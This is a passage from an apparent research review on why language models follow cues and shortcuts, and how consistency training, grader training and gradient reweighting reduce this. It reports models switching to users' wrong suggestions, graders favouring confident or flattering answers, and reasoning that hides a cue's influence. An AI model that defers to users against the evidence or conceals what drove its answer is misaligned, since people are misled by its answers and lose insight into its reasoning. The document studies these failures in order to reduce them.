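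They also checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned the cue when the cue had changed its answer. After BCT, the reasoning mentioned the cue much less often. BCT trains the model to reproduce reasoning written without a cue, so it penalises any mention of one, and readers get less warning that the cue influenced the answer. RMCT mostly avoided this problem, though mentions of the trained cue did fall in GPT-OSS-20B. How much RMCT reduces cue following is less certain. When Gupta and colleagues reran it with the original set-up, the rate of following the trained cue fell from 65% to 36%, but in the logs released by Imran and colleagues it fell to about 14%.

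### All four methods on the same data

The results of these studies are hard to compare because each used its own data, models and tests. In October 2026, Gupta and colleagues reported testing all four methods on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They used the same 1,213 training questions for every method and always put a suggested answer above the question. The models answered with a letter and no reasoning. The tests used 465 new questions with six cue types: the suggested answer, planted earlier answers, distractor facts, wrong worked examples, distractor arguments and black squares.

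Two measures compare a model's answers with and without a cue. Harmful-cue following is the share of questions the model gets right without a cue but changes to a wrong option when a cue suggests it. For example, if a model gets 100 questions right without a cue and switches to the suggested wrong option on 49 of them, the rate is 49%. Helpful-cue following is the share of questions the model gets wrong without a cue but answers correctly when a cue suggests the right option. The table gives harmful-cue following.

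| | Gemma, trained cue | Gemma, held-out cues | Llama, trained cue | Llama, held-out cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 49% | 55% | 56% | 42% |
| BCT | 12% | 42% | 35% | 42% |
| ACT | 24% | 48% | 24% | 33% |
| AttCT | 26% | 49% | 27% | 35% |
| RMCT | 9% | 28% | 4% | 19% |

Every method made the models less likely to follow the trained cue, but most had a weaker effect on the held-out types. Although the averages don't show it, BCT made both models more likely to follow distractor arguments, with Llama's rate rising from 51% to 74%.

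RMCT looks best throughout, but part of its advantage on Gemma comes from a new tendency to answer D. After RMCT, Gemma answered D to 54% of questions without a cue, and a model that favours D will seldom follow a suggestion of A, B or C. Gupta and colleagues adjusted for this by giving the original model a similar preference for D. Against that baseline, RMCT reduced how often Gemma followed held-out cues by only about as much as BCT did. On Llama, RMCT kept a clear lead after the same adjustment.

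Some of BCT's effect on Gemma also did not require training with cues. Training Gemma on its own answers to questions without cues achieved two thirds of BCT's reduction in following the trained cue, though the same control made Llama follow cues more. Training lowered accuracy on the test questions without cues by at most 5 points, but BCT lowered Gemma's accuracy on a separate set of general-knowledge questions from 60% to 51%.

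The ranking of the methods is less reliable than the results they share. Gupta and colleagues kept each method's published configuration, so the methods also differ in how many updates they make and which weights they change. BCT and RMCT were designed for models that reason before answering.

### Correct cues lose their influence too

Harmful-cue following is measured on questions that the model gets right by itself, and helpful-cue following on those that it gets wrong. For a fairer comparison, Gupta and colleagues took questions that a model answered wrongly both before and after training. They added a cue naming either the right answer or another wrong option, and placed it before the answer options. The table shows how often the model gave the suggested answer before and after training. The starting rates differ between rows because each method leaves a different set of questions wrong.

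| | Gemma, correct cue | Gemma, wrong cue | Llama, correct cue | Llama, wrong cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCT | 62% → 6% | 57% → 5% | 63% → 24% | 57% → 17% |
| ACT | 66% → 9% | 58% → 4% | 66% → 18% | 57% → 15% |
| AttCT | 66% → 12% | 59% → 8% | 66% → 21% | 56% → 17% |
| RMCT | 61% → 11% | 56% → 4% | 58% → 5% | 56% → 5% |

Training reduced the influence of correct cues about as much as that of wrong ones. The models lost little selectivity in choosing the suggested option, though, because they had little to begin with. Their selectivity was between 2 and 10 percentage points before training and between 0 and 7 afterwards.

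Across all cue positions, helpful-cue following fell 1.1 to 1.4 times as much as harmful-cue following, except with BCT on Llama, which barely reduced harmful-cue following. Gupta and colleagues had set one half as the highest ratio at which they would call a method selective. Part of the excess arises because the original models followed correct cues more often than wrong ones, but the ratio of proportional reductions is also well above one half.

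This kind of loss was likely, because a model can satisfy all four objectives perfectly by ignoring the cue. None of them rewards a model for accepting a correct suggestion, but reward training with cues that are right half the time does.

### Cues after the answer options

Gupta and colleagues also put the cue in four places: before the question (as in training), just before the answer options, just after them, and at the end of the prompt. The table shows what share of harmful-cue following each method removed. Negative numbers mean that the model followed wrong cues more often than before training.

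| | Before question | Before options | After options | End of prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, BCT | 95% | 89% | 40% | 18% |
| Gemma, ACT | 92% | 79% | 13% | 9% |
| Gemma, AttCT | 91% | 78% | 6% | 3% |
| Gemma, RMCT | 92% | 92% | 54% | 38% |
| Llama, BCT | 72% | 46% | −15% | −21% |
| Llama, ACT | 93% | 70% | 10% | 7% |
| Llama, AttCT | 92% | 67% | 7% | 5% |
| Llama, RMCT | 97% | 92% | 75% | 62% |

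ACT and AttCT removed over 90% of harmful-cue following when the cue came first, but less than 10% when it came last. They would therefore give almost no benefit to a user who pastes in a question and then writes "I think it's B". Only RMCT on Llama kept most of its effect in every position. When the cue came after the options, Gemma's RMCT results came largely from the model's preference for D. Under a stricter count that allows for this preference, they are 18% and 10%.

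ACT worked better on early cues even when Gupta and colleagues compared only early and late cues that the original Llama had followed about equally often. It removed 82% of harmful-cue following when the cue came before the options and 17% when it came after them, so the pattern isn't explained by late cues having been stronger to begin with. This is plausibly because these models process text from left to right, so a cue can affect only how they process the words after it. ACT and AttCT train the model to process the question as if an earlier cue were absent. A cue that comes after the question never affected that processing, so the training has little to correct.

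BCT worked better against cues at the end of the prompt when Gupta and colleagues spread its training cues over all four positions, as Chua and colleagues had varied theirs. The reduction in harmful-cue following there rose from 18% to 93% on Gemma, and on Llama a 21% increase became a 55% reduction. But the reduction for cues placed first fell by about half on Llama, and correct cues still lost at least as much influence as wrong ones.

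### The attention heads that carry the cue

In the companion paper *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) traced how a cue affects the answer. They patched one attention head at a time, replacing its output just before the answer with its output on the prompt without the cue, and recorded whether the model returned to the right answer. Some of the heads that affected the result, which they call readers, attend mostly to the letter the cue suggests. Others, which they call writers, transmit much of the cue's effect to the answer.

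Patching eight heads reversed 69 to 92% of the changed answers in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, while patching eight random heads reversed at most 8%. The same few heads were involved in the response to four cue types: suggested answers, planted earlier answers, distractor facts and wrong worked examples. This overlap may explain why training on one cue type partly carries over to others. However, the effect was spread over more heads in Qwen-2.5-14B, and the heads had only a modest effect when models wrote free-form answers.

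The models still used these heads after consistency training. In the October comparison, Gupta and colleagues patched the heads in the trained models and corrected 60 to 91% of the remaining cue-induced errors, compared with 65 to 82% in the original models. Patching random heads corrected at most 12%. If training had removed the mechanism, patching these heads would have corrected few errors.

To find what the training had changed, the researchers copied attention weights from the trained models into the original models, one block of layers at a time. For ACT and AttCT, copying either of the two blocks before the heads reproduced about half to three quarters of the corrected answers, while copying the layers after the heads reproduced at most 8%. So these two methods seem to reduce how much of the cue reaches the heads. The test did not work for RMCT, which also changes other kinds of weights.

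Irpan and colleagues had earlier concluded, from how the losses changed during training, that BCT works differently from the methods that act on a model's internal state. Gautam and colleagues had concluded the same from the average direction in which each method shifts the activations. Neither group measured the heads that carry the cue, so the methods may change the activations in different ways and still weaken the same mechanism.

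### Pretraining or later training?

Sharma and colleagues found that people's preferences reward agreement, which suggests that models learn to follow cues when developers turn them into assistants. But Gupta and colleagues found that the mechanism exists before assistant training. Most of the pretrained models they tested already followed cues when they read questions as plain text. Replacing the key heads' weights in a finished assistant with their pretrained versions barely changed how often it followed cues. Yao and colleagues had likewise found that models defer to claims in the prompt even before any fine-tuning.

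Pretrained models seem to resist cues when researchers test them in chat format, with marked turns for user and assistant, but only because most of them can't answer properly in that format, which leaves few correct answers for a cue to change. When Gupta and colleagues compared six pretrained models with their assistant versions in plain text, they found that assistant training had significantly reduced cue following in four and increased it in one.

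A pretrained model's tendency to follow wrong cues carries over to chat after surprisingly little fine-tuning. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none containing a cue. It then followed wrong cues in chat at least as often as the same base model fine-tuned on 939,000 examples. Even 200 examples of computer code had nearly the same effect.

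Reinforcement learning, the final training stage, then increased the cue's effect in 12 of 13 tests on Tulu-3 and OLMo-2, two series of models with public intermediate versions. In that stage, rewards come from a program that checks answers, so a preference for agreeable answers can't be the whole explanation. Swapping the attention patterns of six middle layers between the versions before and after this stage moved each version's response to suggested answers 61 to 73% of the way to the other's. The largest model, with 70 billion parameters, showed no increase, but that stage had hardly changed its weights.

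These results suggest that pretraining creates the mechanism for following cues and later training determines how strongly a model uses it. Filtering sycophantic examples out of assistant training is unlikely to remove cue following, because about 200 examples without any cue are enough to elicit it.

### What later fine-tuning undoes

If training on ordinary examples can make a model follow cues more often, it may also weaken a remedy for cue following. In the October comparison, Gupta and colleagues trained each model further on 2,000 harmless instructions, then measured how often it followed the trained cue when the cue was wrong.

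| | Gemma, before | Gemma, after | Llama, before | Llama, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 49% | 59% | 56% | 70% |
| BCT | 12% | 19% | 35% | 49% |
| ACT | 24% | 33% | 24% | 43% |
| AttCT | 26% | 36% | 27% | 43% |
| RMCT | 9% | 20% | 4% | 19% |

After the extra fine-tuning, every model followed cues more often, including those that had never had consistency training. Most of the rise therefore seems to be a general effect of the extra fine-tuning rather than a weakness of consistency training. The models that had received consistency training still followed wrong cues less often than the original model did before the extra fine-tuning. The rise is still a practical problem for developers, because on Llama, BCT, ACT and AttCT lost more than half of their original improvement.

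### Targets that depend on whether the cue is correct

If the methods reduce a model's use of correct cues because the training targets are chosen without regard to correctness, changing the targets might help. Gupta and colleagues tried two modified versions of BCT.

A variant called gold-gated BCT uses the correct answers to choose its training targets. It keeps the model's own answer as the target when that answer is correct. When the model's answer is wrong but the cue names the correct one, it uses the correct answer instead, and it drops all other questions. Unlike ordinary BCT, this variant needs labels.

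Bayes-BCT needs no labels. It assumes the user is right with a fixed probability, such as 80%, and computes the target by multiplying the model's own probability for each option by the probability that the user would make the same suggestion if that option were correct, then rescaling. Suppose an unsure model gives C 50%, B 30%, and A and D 10% each, and the user suggests B. The user would do so with probability 0.8 if B were correct, and with probability 0.2/3, or about 0.067, if another option were correct. The new weight is 0.30 × 0.8 = 0.24 for B and 0.50 × 0.067 = 0.033 for C, and after rescaling B gets 84%. If the model instead gave C 97% and each other option 1%, B would get only 11%. Ideally, training on these targets would produce a model that accepts suggestions when it is unsure and resists them when it is confident.

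Neither gold-gated BCT nor Bayes-BCT taught the model to ignore only harmful cues. On Gemma, ordinary BCT lowered harmful-cue following by 30 points and helpful-cue following by 38. Gold-gated BCT lowered them by 23 and 24 points, and Bayes-BCT by 19 and 28, so both versions had a smaller effect than ordinary BCT on both kinds of cue. On Llama, neither version clearly reduced harmful-cue following.

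Better targets might still work despite these failures. Bayes-BCT assumed that users were right 80% of the time, while only 20% of the training cues were correct. Correct and incorrect cues also have the same wording, so a model that follows cues selectively has to rely on its own knowledge and confidence. Small models may be unable to learn to do this from about 1,200 examples.

Reducing a model's attention to the cue, without any training, involves a similar trade-off. Gupta and colleagues cut attention to a suggested answer by 90%. In Gemma-2-2B, this removed 75% of the errors that wrong suggestions had added, but also 76% of the accuracy that correct ones had added. In a smaller test on Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 85% and 60%.

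### Is it enough to ignore every cue?

One objection to consistency training is that it can teach a model to ignore every suggestion instead of judging each one. This protects the model from wrong suggestions but also keeps it from using correct ones. Evidence of this drawback also comes from models larger than the two small ones. According to Gupta and colleagues, Tang and Khanna (2026) trained two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models on targets equivalent to BCT's and found that the models agreed less often with users who suggested the correct answer.

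The reply is that most such cues deserve no weight. This is clearly right for black squares, the first letter of an option and the order of two texts, which a model loses nothing by ignoring. Models without this training also follow users' suggestions regardless of how much the users know. Gemma-2-2B chose the suggested option on 71% of questions when the user began "I know nothing about this topic and I'm almost certainly wrong", compared with 14% for the same option when the user made no suggestion.

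A sincere suggestion from a user is different, because its value depends on how often such users are right. Let a be the model's accuracy without suggestions, c the share of suggestions that are correct, F helpful-cue following and H harmful-cue following. If users are right equally often on the questions that the model knows and on those that it doesn't, and a correct suggestion never spoils a right answer, then suggestions change accuracy by

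(1 − a)cF − a(1 − c)H

A model that ignores all suggestions has F = H = 0, so its accuracy stays at a. A model that follows suggestions is more accurate than one that ignores them when c is above aH / (aH + (1 − a)F). For the original Llama-3.1-8B, with the cue before the options, a is about 0.55, H about 0.39 and F about 0.65, so the break-even point is about 42%. Following suggestions would raise this model's accuracy by about 4 points if half of them were correct, but lower it by 11 points if only a fifth were correct, as in the training data.

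With the same rates of following, a model that is right 90% of the time by itself would break even only if its users were right 84% of the time. The reply is therefore stronger for models that know much more than their users, and weaker for small models and expert users. The true break-even point is probably higher than these figures, because people tend to be wrong more often on the questions that models also find hard.

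Like rewriting, consistency training is harder to apply to everyday traps such as the car-wash question, which contains no cue to remove. RMCT needs only related prompts that should get a given answer equally often, so it could in principle train a model to answer "drive" equally often whether the car wash is 50 metres or 5 kilometres away. None of the four original studies tried this. The training would also have to leave out errands such as buying a gift card, where the answer should change with the distance.

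## Training a model to reason about its shortcuts

For everyday traps, which contain no cue to ignore, developers could instead train a model to notice the tempting answer and reason its way to the correct one. For the car-wash question, a training example might include the reasoning that a distance of 50 metres makes walking attractive, followed by the question of where the car has to be. A model that answers "drive" after such training may have learned only to give that answer by default.

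### Intuitive and deliberate answers

In *Reasoning on a Spectrum*, Ziabari, Ghazizadeh and colleagues (2025) trained models to prefer either quick, intuitive answers or slow, deliberate ones, which psychologists call System 1 and System 2 thinking. They built 2,000 questions around ten heuristics, including anchoring (relying too much on the first offer or figure one sees) and the halo effect (letting one good quality influence one's whole judgement). An expert wrote one question for each heuristic, with both an intuitive and a deliberate answer. GPT-4o then produced more in the same style, and the expert edited about a fifth of the answers.

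One question is whether the newest seafood restaurant is the best in town. The intuitive answer is that it must be, since it is the most popular. The deliberate answer is that popularity doesn't guarantee quality, so it is better to read reviews first. GPT-4o's deliberate answers were at first much longer than the intuitive ones, and a model could have learned just to prefer long answers, so the researchers had GPT-4o even out the lengths. The two types then averaged 82 and 84 tokens (words or pieces of words).

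They trained Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on these pairs with two preference methods. One was direct preference optimization, which needs no separate preference model and minimises

−log σ(β[(log p(w) − log p₀(w)) − (log p(l) − log p₀(l))])

In this formula, w is the preferred answer and l is the other one, p is the probability that the model now gives an answer, p₀ is that probability before training, β is a constant, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the other. Swapping w and l trains an intuitive model instead of a deliberate one, using the same questions and answers. The table shows Llama's accuracy with this method.

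| Test | Original | Deliberate | Intuitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| AddSub (addition and subtraction) | 82.5% | 89.9% | 80.8% |
| SingleEq (one-equation problems) | 90.7% | 94.4% | 77.2% |
| SVAMP (reworded arithmetic) | 80.5% | 85.4% | 78.0% |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 78.5% | 79.4% | 77.0% |
| Joining the last letters of words | 84.0% | 86.2% | 83.8% |
| Tracking coin flips | 94.2% | 93.8% | 93.4% |
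| CommonSenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 71.4% | 71.4% | 72.8% |
| StrategyQA (yes/no questions with unstated steps) | 67.6% | 60.9% | 68.2% |

The deliberate model improved on arithmetic even though the training pairs were about everyday judgements, which suggests that a more careful style carries over to other kinds of question. The intuitive model gained at most 1.4 points on the two commonsense tests. The largest losses were much smaller with the other training method, SimPO. The deliberate model lost 0.2 points on StrategyQA instead of 6.7, and the intuitive model lost 3.3 points on SingleEq instead of 13.5.

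Hedging may explain some of the deliberate model's loss on StrategyQA, which requires yes-or-no answers. Ziabari and colleagues found that, on commonsense questions, deliberate models used words such as "might" more often and gave definite answers less often.

They also trained seven models on mixtures in which the intuitive answer was the preferred one for between one eighth and seven eighths of the questions. Accuracy changed smoothly from one extreme to the other. The mixture therefore controls how deliberate the model is in general, but it doesn't teach the model which questions need deliberation, which is what would help with the car-wash question.

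The training data also have weaknesses. The researchers describe both answers as valid, but one of the intuitive answers is that a diet works because celebrities swear by it. The seafood question appears three times in their list of ten starting examples, once as the example of the planning fallacy (underestimating how long a task will take), which it doesn't illustrate. More importantly, the tests measured arithmetic, symbol manipulation and general common sense, so they don't show whether the deliberate models made fewer errors from anchoring or any of the other nine heuristics.

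### Teaching graders about misleading features

Language models that grade other models' answers can favour an answer for reasons that have nothing to do with its quality. For example, a grader may prefer "Undoubtedly, 0.11 is greater than 0.9" to a plain statement of the opposite, because it sounds confident. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained graders to see through 12 such features:

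- **In the answer:** length, references to authorities, attractive formatting, a confident tone, agreement with the user, emotional tone, concrete detail, and remarks that reveal the writer's gender or race.
- **Around the answer:** its position, a claim that most people prefer it, and a phrase such as "wait, let me think about it" between two answers, which makes the second look like a correction.

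The grader first learns to imitate explanations that GPT-4o wrote for 100 examples of each type. It then receives rewards for judging pairs of answers, some ordinary and some altered so that a misleading feature favours the worse answer. For features of the answer itself, GPT-4o replaced the worse answer with a new one that contains subtle errors and displays the feature prominently. GPT-4o then checked whether the better answer was still better, and the researchers discarded the 11.9% of cases where it wasn't.

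A correct verdict earns 1 point, a wrong one earns nothing, and an incorrectly formatted reply loses half a point. The grader judges each pair four times, and training makes verdicts with above-average rewards more likely.

The test consists of 4,504 pairs of answers that people had already judged, each in an original and an altered version. Two experts checked a sample of 100 altered pairs and found that the better answer was still better in 97. Among 18 existing graders, the rate of harmful-cue following, with the added feature as the cue, ranged from 10.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a commercial model from early 2025, to 42.4% for Prometheus-7B, a model trained specifically for grading.

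The next table shows what each stage did for Qwen2.5-7B. RewardBench is a general test of graders.

| Training | Original pairs correct | Altered pairs correct | Harmful-cue following | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.8% | 61.4% | 26.9% | 68.3% |
| Explanations only | 72.8% | 60.8% | 26.4% | 68.8% |
| Rewards only | 71.7% | 76.5% | 12.7% | 76.2% |
| Both | 72.1% | 77.4% | 10.8% | 79.7% |
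| Both, without altered pairs | 73.1% | 64.9% | 20.7% | 80.4% |

Training the model to imitate explanations barely helped by itself. Training with rewards produced most of the reduction. Even without altered pairs, the two stages together achieved more than a third of the total reduction, so part of the benefit comes from the model becoming a better grader in general.

Training on explanations before training with rewards helped somewhat, but only when the explanations came from certain models. Without the first stage, harmful-cue following ended at 12.7%. It ended at 10.8% with explanations from GPT-4o and 12.1% with those from DeepSeek R1, but at 14.1% with those from Gemini 2.0 Flash. Training runs vary, so differences of one or two points may not mean much.

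Adding more altered pairs didn't help either. The best result came from one altered pair for every four ordinary ones. With equal numbers of each, the model followed harmful cues 11.9% of the time and its RewardBench score fell to 75.2%.

### Signs of overcorrection

The trained grader was right on 77.4% of the altered pairs but only 72.1% of the originals. A grader that had learned to ignore the added features would do about equally well on both. This suggests that the trained grader now penalizes answers for some of those features. The rewriting probably didn't make the worse answers easier to reject, since all 18 other graders did worse on the altered pairs.

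By a rough estimate from the published percentages, altering the pairs corrected about 47% of the trained grader's wrong verdicts on the originals, compared with 33% of the untrained model's. So the trained grader often seems to have used the feature to pick which answer to reject.

In training and most of the tests, the feature favours the worse answer, so a grader could score well by marking down every confident answer. A paired test would also add the feature to the better answer.

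Gender and race come closest to such a test, because the remark (such as "I am a woman") appears in the better answer in the test but in worse answers in training. A grader that had learned to mark down such remarks would do badly on these pairs. Separate scores for gender and race after training would be more informative than the overall score, which also includes ten types where marking down the feature helps.

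Zhou and colleagues also trained graders that output only a score. For Qwen2.5-7B, training with altered pairs lowered harmful-cue following from 30.4% to 12.2%. These graders also did better on altered pairs (80.5%) than on originals (75.5%). A model can evidently stop following a misleading feature without reasoning about it in words. The reduction in graders that write explanations is therefore weak evidence that they recognise the error.

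### Finding the examples that teach a shortcut

Developers who know which features mislead a model can write training examples about them. In *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose a method for cases where developers don't know these features. It looks for the training examples that teach a shortcut and reduces their influence.

For each example, the training program computes a gradient, which describes how every weight should change to fit that example better. Cao and colleagues look for two signs in it:

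- **Poor alignment.** The gradient points in a different direction from the changes that would help on a separate validation set, whose answers require the intended rule. Their measure A is 1 if the directions are the same, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite.
- **Concentration on the answer.** Most of the gradient comes from the words of the final answer rather than the reasoning before it, which suggests that the model is learning what to answer and not how to work it out. R is the answer's share, from 0 to 1.

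With the settings they chose, the two signs combine into a score S and a weight for the example:

S = max(0, 0.3 − A) + max(0, R − 0.5)

weight = e^(−3S)

An example with A = 0.4 and R = 0.4 shows neither sign, so S is 0 and it keeps its full weight of 1. An example with A = 0 and R = 0.8 has S = 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6, and its weight falls to about 0.17.

A second step, called gradient surgery, edits the gradients of suspicious examples. It halves the part that comes from the answer words when R is high, and removes the component along the validation direction when A is low. This makes sense if the gradient points against that direction (A below 0), but the rule also applies when A is between 0 and 0.3, where the removed component would have helped.

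They tested the method on three artificial tasks with a model of 3.2 million parameters, roughly a thousandth the size of the smallest chat models in common use. One task is to determine whether two numbers add up to at least 10, and the shortcut is to check whether the first is at least 5. The answers follow the shortcut in 70% of the 2,000 training examples and the true rule in the other 30%. The table gives averages over the three tasks.

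| Training | Accuracy where the shortcut is right | Accuracy where the shortcut is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68.8% | 19.4% |
| Reduced weights only | 75.2% | 40.1% |
| Gradient surgery only | 73.5% | 40.5% |
| Both | 92.5% | 87.9% |

On the questions where the shortcut is wrong, the best of eleven other methods reached 54.6%. That method discards examples that are very easy for the model. The gain from combining the two steps far exceeds the sum of their separate gains.

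The 68.8% for ordinary training is oddly low, though, because a model that followed the shortcut would get every question in the middle column right. In a separate comparison of settings, the configuration that Cao and colleagues chose scored 87.6% and 74.2% instead of 92.5% and 87.9%. The improvement over ordinary training is large either way, but its exact size is uncertain.

The tasks also make detection easier than it would be in practice. The training answers that follow the shortcut are false, for example that 7 + 1 is at least 10, whereas in real data such as MNLI, the examples that teach a shortcut mostly have correct answers. The method also needs a validation set on which the intended rule determines the answers, here 500 examples per task. None of the eleven rival methods adds those 500 examples to the training data, which would be an obvious comparison.

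### Errors that the training left out

A model that has learned to recognise a kind of mistake should also catch versions that were not in its training data. Zhou and colleagues trained and tested their graders on the same 12 features, and Cao and colleagues trained a separate model for each task, so neither study tested this.

In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this for a separate model that detects bias. The detector reads a grader's verdict and, if it finds signs of bias, writes an explanation for the grader to consider before judging again. *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge* (2025) introduced the detector. Its training material was 500 examples for each of four biases (position, length, majority opinion and emotional tone) and 1,670 explanations from a reasoning model.

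Yin and colleagues also tested the 8-billion-parameter detector on three other features: invented citations, a confident tone and professional formatting. They used it with three graders, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-OSS-120B and Gemma 4 26B. It lowered accuracy in five of the nine combinations of feature and grader.

That count makes the detector look worse than it was. The losses were at most 2.6 points, while accuracy on invented citations rose by 2.4 to 10.8 points for all three graders. Averaged over the nine combinations, the detector raised accuracy by about 1.2 points, though it is unreliable on new biases. It also failed on a bias it had been trained to detect. With its help, all three graders gave consistent verdicts less often when the two answers swapped places, and Gemma's consistency fell from 83.7% to 60.4%.

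Better evidence of transfer comes from *Failing to Falsify*, by Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026). They studied confirmation bias with a classic psychological game in which the player must discover a hidden rule about three numbers. A player told that 2, 4, 6 fits the rule might guess that all the numbers must be even, and then test 8, 10, 12. A yes would fit that guess, but also many other rules. Testing 1, 3, 5 is more informative, because a yes would prove the guess wrong.

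In a number game, Jhaveri and colleagues prompted Qwen3 models to propose numbers opposite to the previous ones in some respect. They then fine-tuned each model on 72,000 of its own moves from these games, with the instruction removed from the prompt. In the number game, the fine-tuned models did about as well without the instruction as the originals did with it.

The habit carried over to a different game, in which the player must find which objects switch on a machine. The original models with 8 and 32 billion parameters solved 32% and 57% of these games. The fine-tuned models did better, though not as well as the originals did when given an instruction written for this game (40% and 86%).

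The fine-tuned models also did better on hard mathematics problems when they could try up to five more times after a wrong answer. With these retries, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 60% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, while the original model scored 33%. The larger model's gain, from 73% to 80%, could easily be due to chance. The researchers told the models when an answer was wrong, so the result shows that the fine-tuned models were more likely to try another approach, not that they could notice their own mistakes.

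Training a model to reason at length doesn't guarantee such transfer. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) describes an earlier test of eight biases in which the reasoning models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1 resisted framing better than other models but had no comparable advantage on the other biases.

### Recognition or new answers

Three signs indicate that a model recognises an error: it avoids errors of the same kind that it has not seen before, it still gives the intuitive answer when that answer is right, and its explanation matches its choice. In the car wash example, a model that shows all three would also account for the need to get a flat tyre to the tyre shop, would recommend walking to buy a gift card, and would recommend driving for the reason it gives. The table shows which of these signs each study tested.

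| Study | Errors left out of training | Cases where the intuitive answer is right | Explanation matches choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziabari and colleagues | No, only general reasoning tests | Partly, through commonsense questions | No |
| Zhou and colleagues | No | Partly, through original pairs and general tests | No |
| Cao and colleagues | No | Yes | Partly, through a "reasoning" score |
| Yin and colleagues, on the detector | Yes | No | No |
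| Jhaveri and colleagues | Yes | No | No |

In the number game, the intuitive approach of testing numbers that fit the guess is sometimes the best one. If a player guesses "even numbers" and the hidden rule is "even numbers above 10", then testing 2, 4, 6 gets the answer "no", which disproves the guess. Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge this, but their hidden rules are mostly broad, which favours a player who always tests numbers that don't fit the guess. The same training might make a model worse at games with narrow rules.

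Cao and colleagues included questions where the shortcut works, and accuracy on them rose. So the model didn't just learn to reverse the shortcut, which would have given it a score near zero on those questions.

### Explanations that match the choice

The reward that Zhou and colleagues used depends on the verdict and the format, so a grader can earn full marks with an explanation unrelated to its decision. Cao and colleagues' reasoning score doesn't settle whether a model's explanation reflects how it reached its answer. On the addition task, the score is identical to accuracy for every method listed, so it adds no information. On a task about cause and effect, their method reached 90.2% accuracy but only 71.2% on the reasoning score, which may mean that some right answers came with faulty reasoning.

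One way to check whether a model's explanation is faithful is to see whether it acknowledges that a cue affected the answer. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (2025) uses a grader that counts the cue as acknowledged only if the response makes clear that the cue led to the choice. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) uses a similar test but argues that an explanation can be faithful without mentioning the cue.

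A model can also identify the problem in its explanation and still not change its choice. Yin and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6, with no extra training, to review its own verdicts for bias towards authority. In 106 cases it had wrongly preferred an answer with invented citations, and the review corrected only 28 of them. Typically, the model recognised that the citation was invented and the claim false, but still concluded that its verdict was unbiased because the answer was relevant to the question. Warning the model before its first verdict corrected 62 of the 106 cases.

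## Whether a remedy holds under difficulty and added load

Researchers tested most of these remedies on short, tidy questions. In ordinary use, a warning about shortcuts may be one line in a prompt that also contains documents, an earlier conversation and many other instructions, and it might help much less. The idea of testing remedies under added load comes from psychology, where researchers give people a second task while they reason and expect them to give more intuitive answers.

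### People reasoning under load

Many of these experiments use syllogisms, such as "All flowers need water. Roses need water. Therefore roses are flowers." The conclusion is true but doesn't follow from the premises, and people often accept it because they believe it, an error psychologists call belief bias. *Belief Bias Effect in Older Adults* describes a classic experiment in which people solved syllogisms while doing a second task. Producing random numbers made their reasoning worse, but tapping or repeating speech sounds did not. The experimenters concluded that solving syllogisms requires the part of working memory that controls attention, which producing random numbers also uses.

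Lower accuracy under load does not necessarily mean more belief bias, because a distracted person may simply guess. Newer experiments therefore ask for two answers, one under load and one without limits. In *Humans and LLMs rate deliberation as superior to intuition*, participants saw a grid with four crosses for two seconds, had six seconds to rate a short story, and then picked out the grid from four candidates. Afterwards they rated the story again with no deadline and no grid to remember. A second version used five crosses, a bigger grid and a shorter deadline, because nobody has established how much load it takes to prevent deliberation.

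The results of such experiments are disputed. According to *Conflict Detection and Logical Complexity*, people under a deadline or memory load still often gave the logical answer and accepted valid conclusions more often than invalid ones, which in a paired test would be selectivity above zero. Some psychologists infer that simple logic is intuitive. Trippas, Thompson and Handley (2016), in *When fast logic meets slow belief*, argue for a model in which people process logic and belief in parallel, so belief doesn't always come first. *Conflict detection with invalid inferences* calls the claim of intuitive logic controversial, and critics suspect that the problems also differed in content or format. The human evidence is stronger for the claim that load impairs reasoning than for the claim that load exposes a heuristic that reasoning had been suppressing.

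### What carries over to a language model

A person who memorises a grid has to keep it in mind while answering a question. A language model has a second task only if the prompt contains one, and even then the words it has to remember stay in the prompt, where it can look them up. The closest equivalent of a deadline is a limit on how much reasoning the model may write before answering, because a model doesn't have less time to think when someone is in a hurry.

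Shang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *United Minds or Isolated Agents?*, describe the resemblance between human and machine load as functional, not mechanistic. In a small pilot, they measured perplexity, which is high when a model assigns low probability to the correct answer text. More complex instructions lowered perplexity on hard tasks from 120.5 to 85.4 but raised it slightly on easy ones, from 3.37 to 3.45. They interpret the rise as a sign that unneeded instructions add load. If so, a warning meant to reduce errors could also add load, but the rise is tiny and perplexity is not an error rate.

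### Four ways to make a question harder

A question can be made harder in several ways, and a remedy might hold under one but fail under another. In an example from *Adieu Bias*, a study of human intuition, a survey covers 995 Americans and 5 French people. One person, drawn at random, loves wine, often goes on strike and has a full month of paid holiday. Is this person American or French? Many people think "French", but the right answer is "American". The table shows ways to make the question harder without changing that answer.

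| What changes | Harder version |
|---|---|
| The task itself | Describe the Americans as five groups of 199 |
| The presentation | Put ten unrelated survey results around the question |
| The strength of the temptation | Add another detail that fits the stereotype |
| The room for reasoning | Ask for one word, with no reasoning before it |

Strengthening the temptation to take a shortcut can also change the correct answer, because an added detail can be real evidence. In a problem where Americans outnumber the French by 199 to 1, "American" remains the more likely answer only if the whole description is less than 199 times as common among the French as among the Americans. The name "Pierre" might well be more than 199 times as common among the French. Li and colleagues avoided this problem in the car wash question by varying the distance to the car wash, which doesn't change the answer because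 the car has to be there either way.

### How much presentation alone can cost

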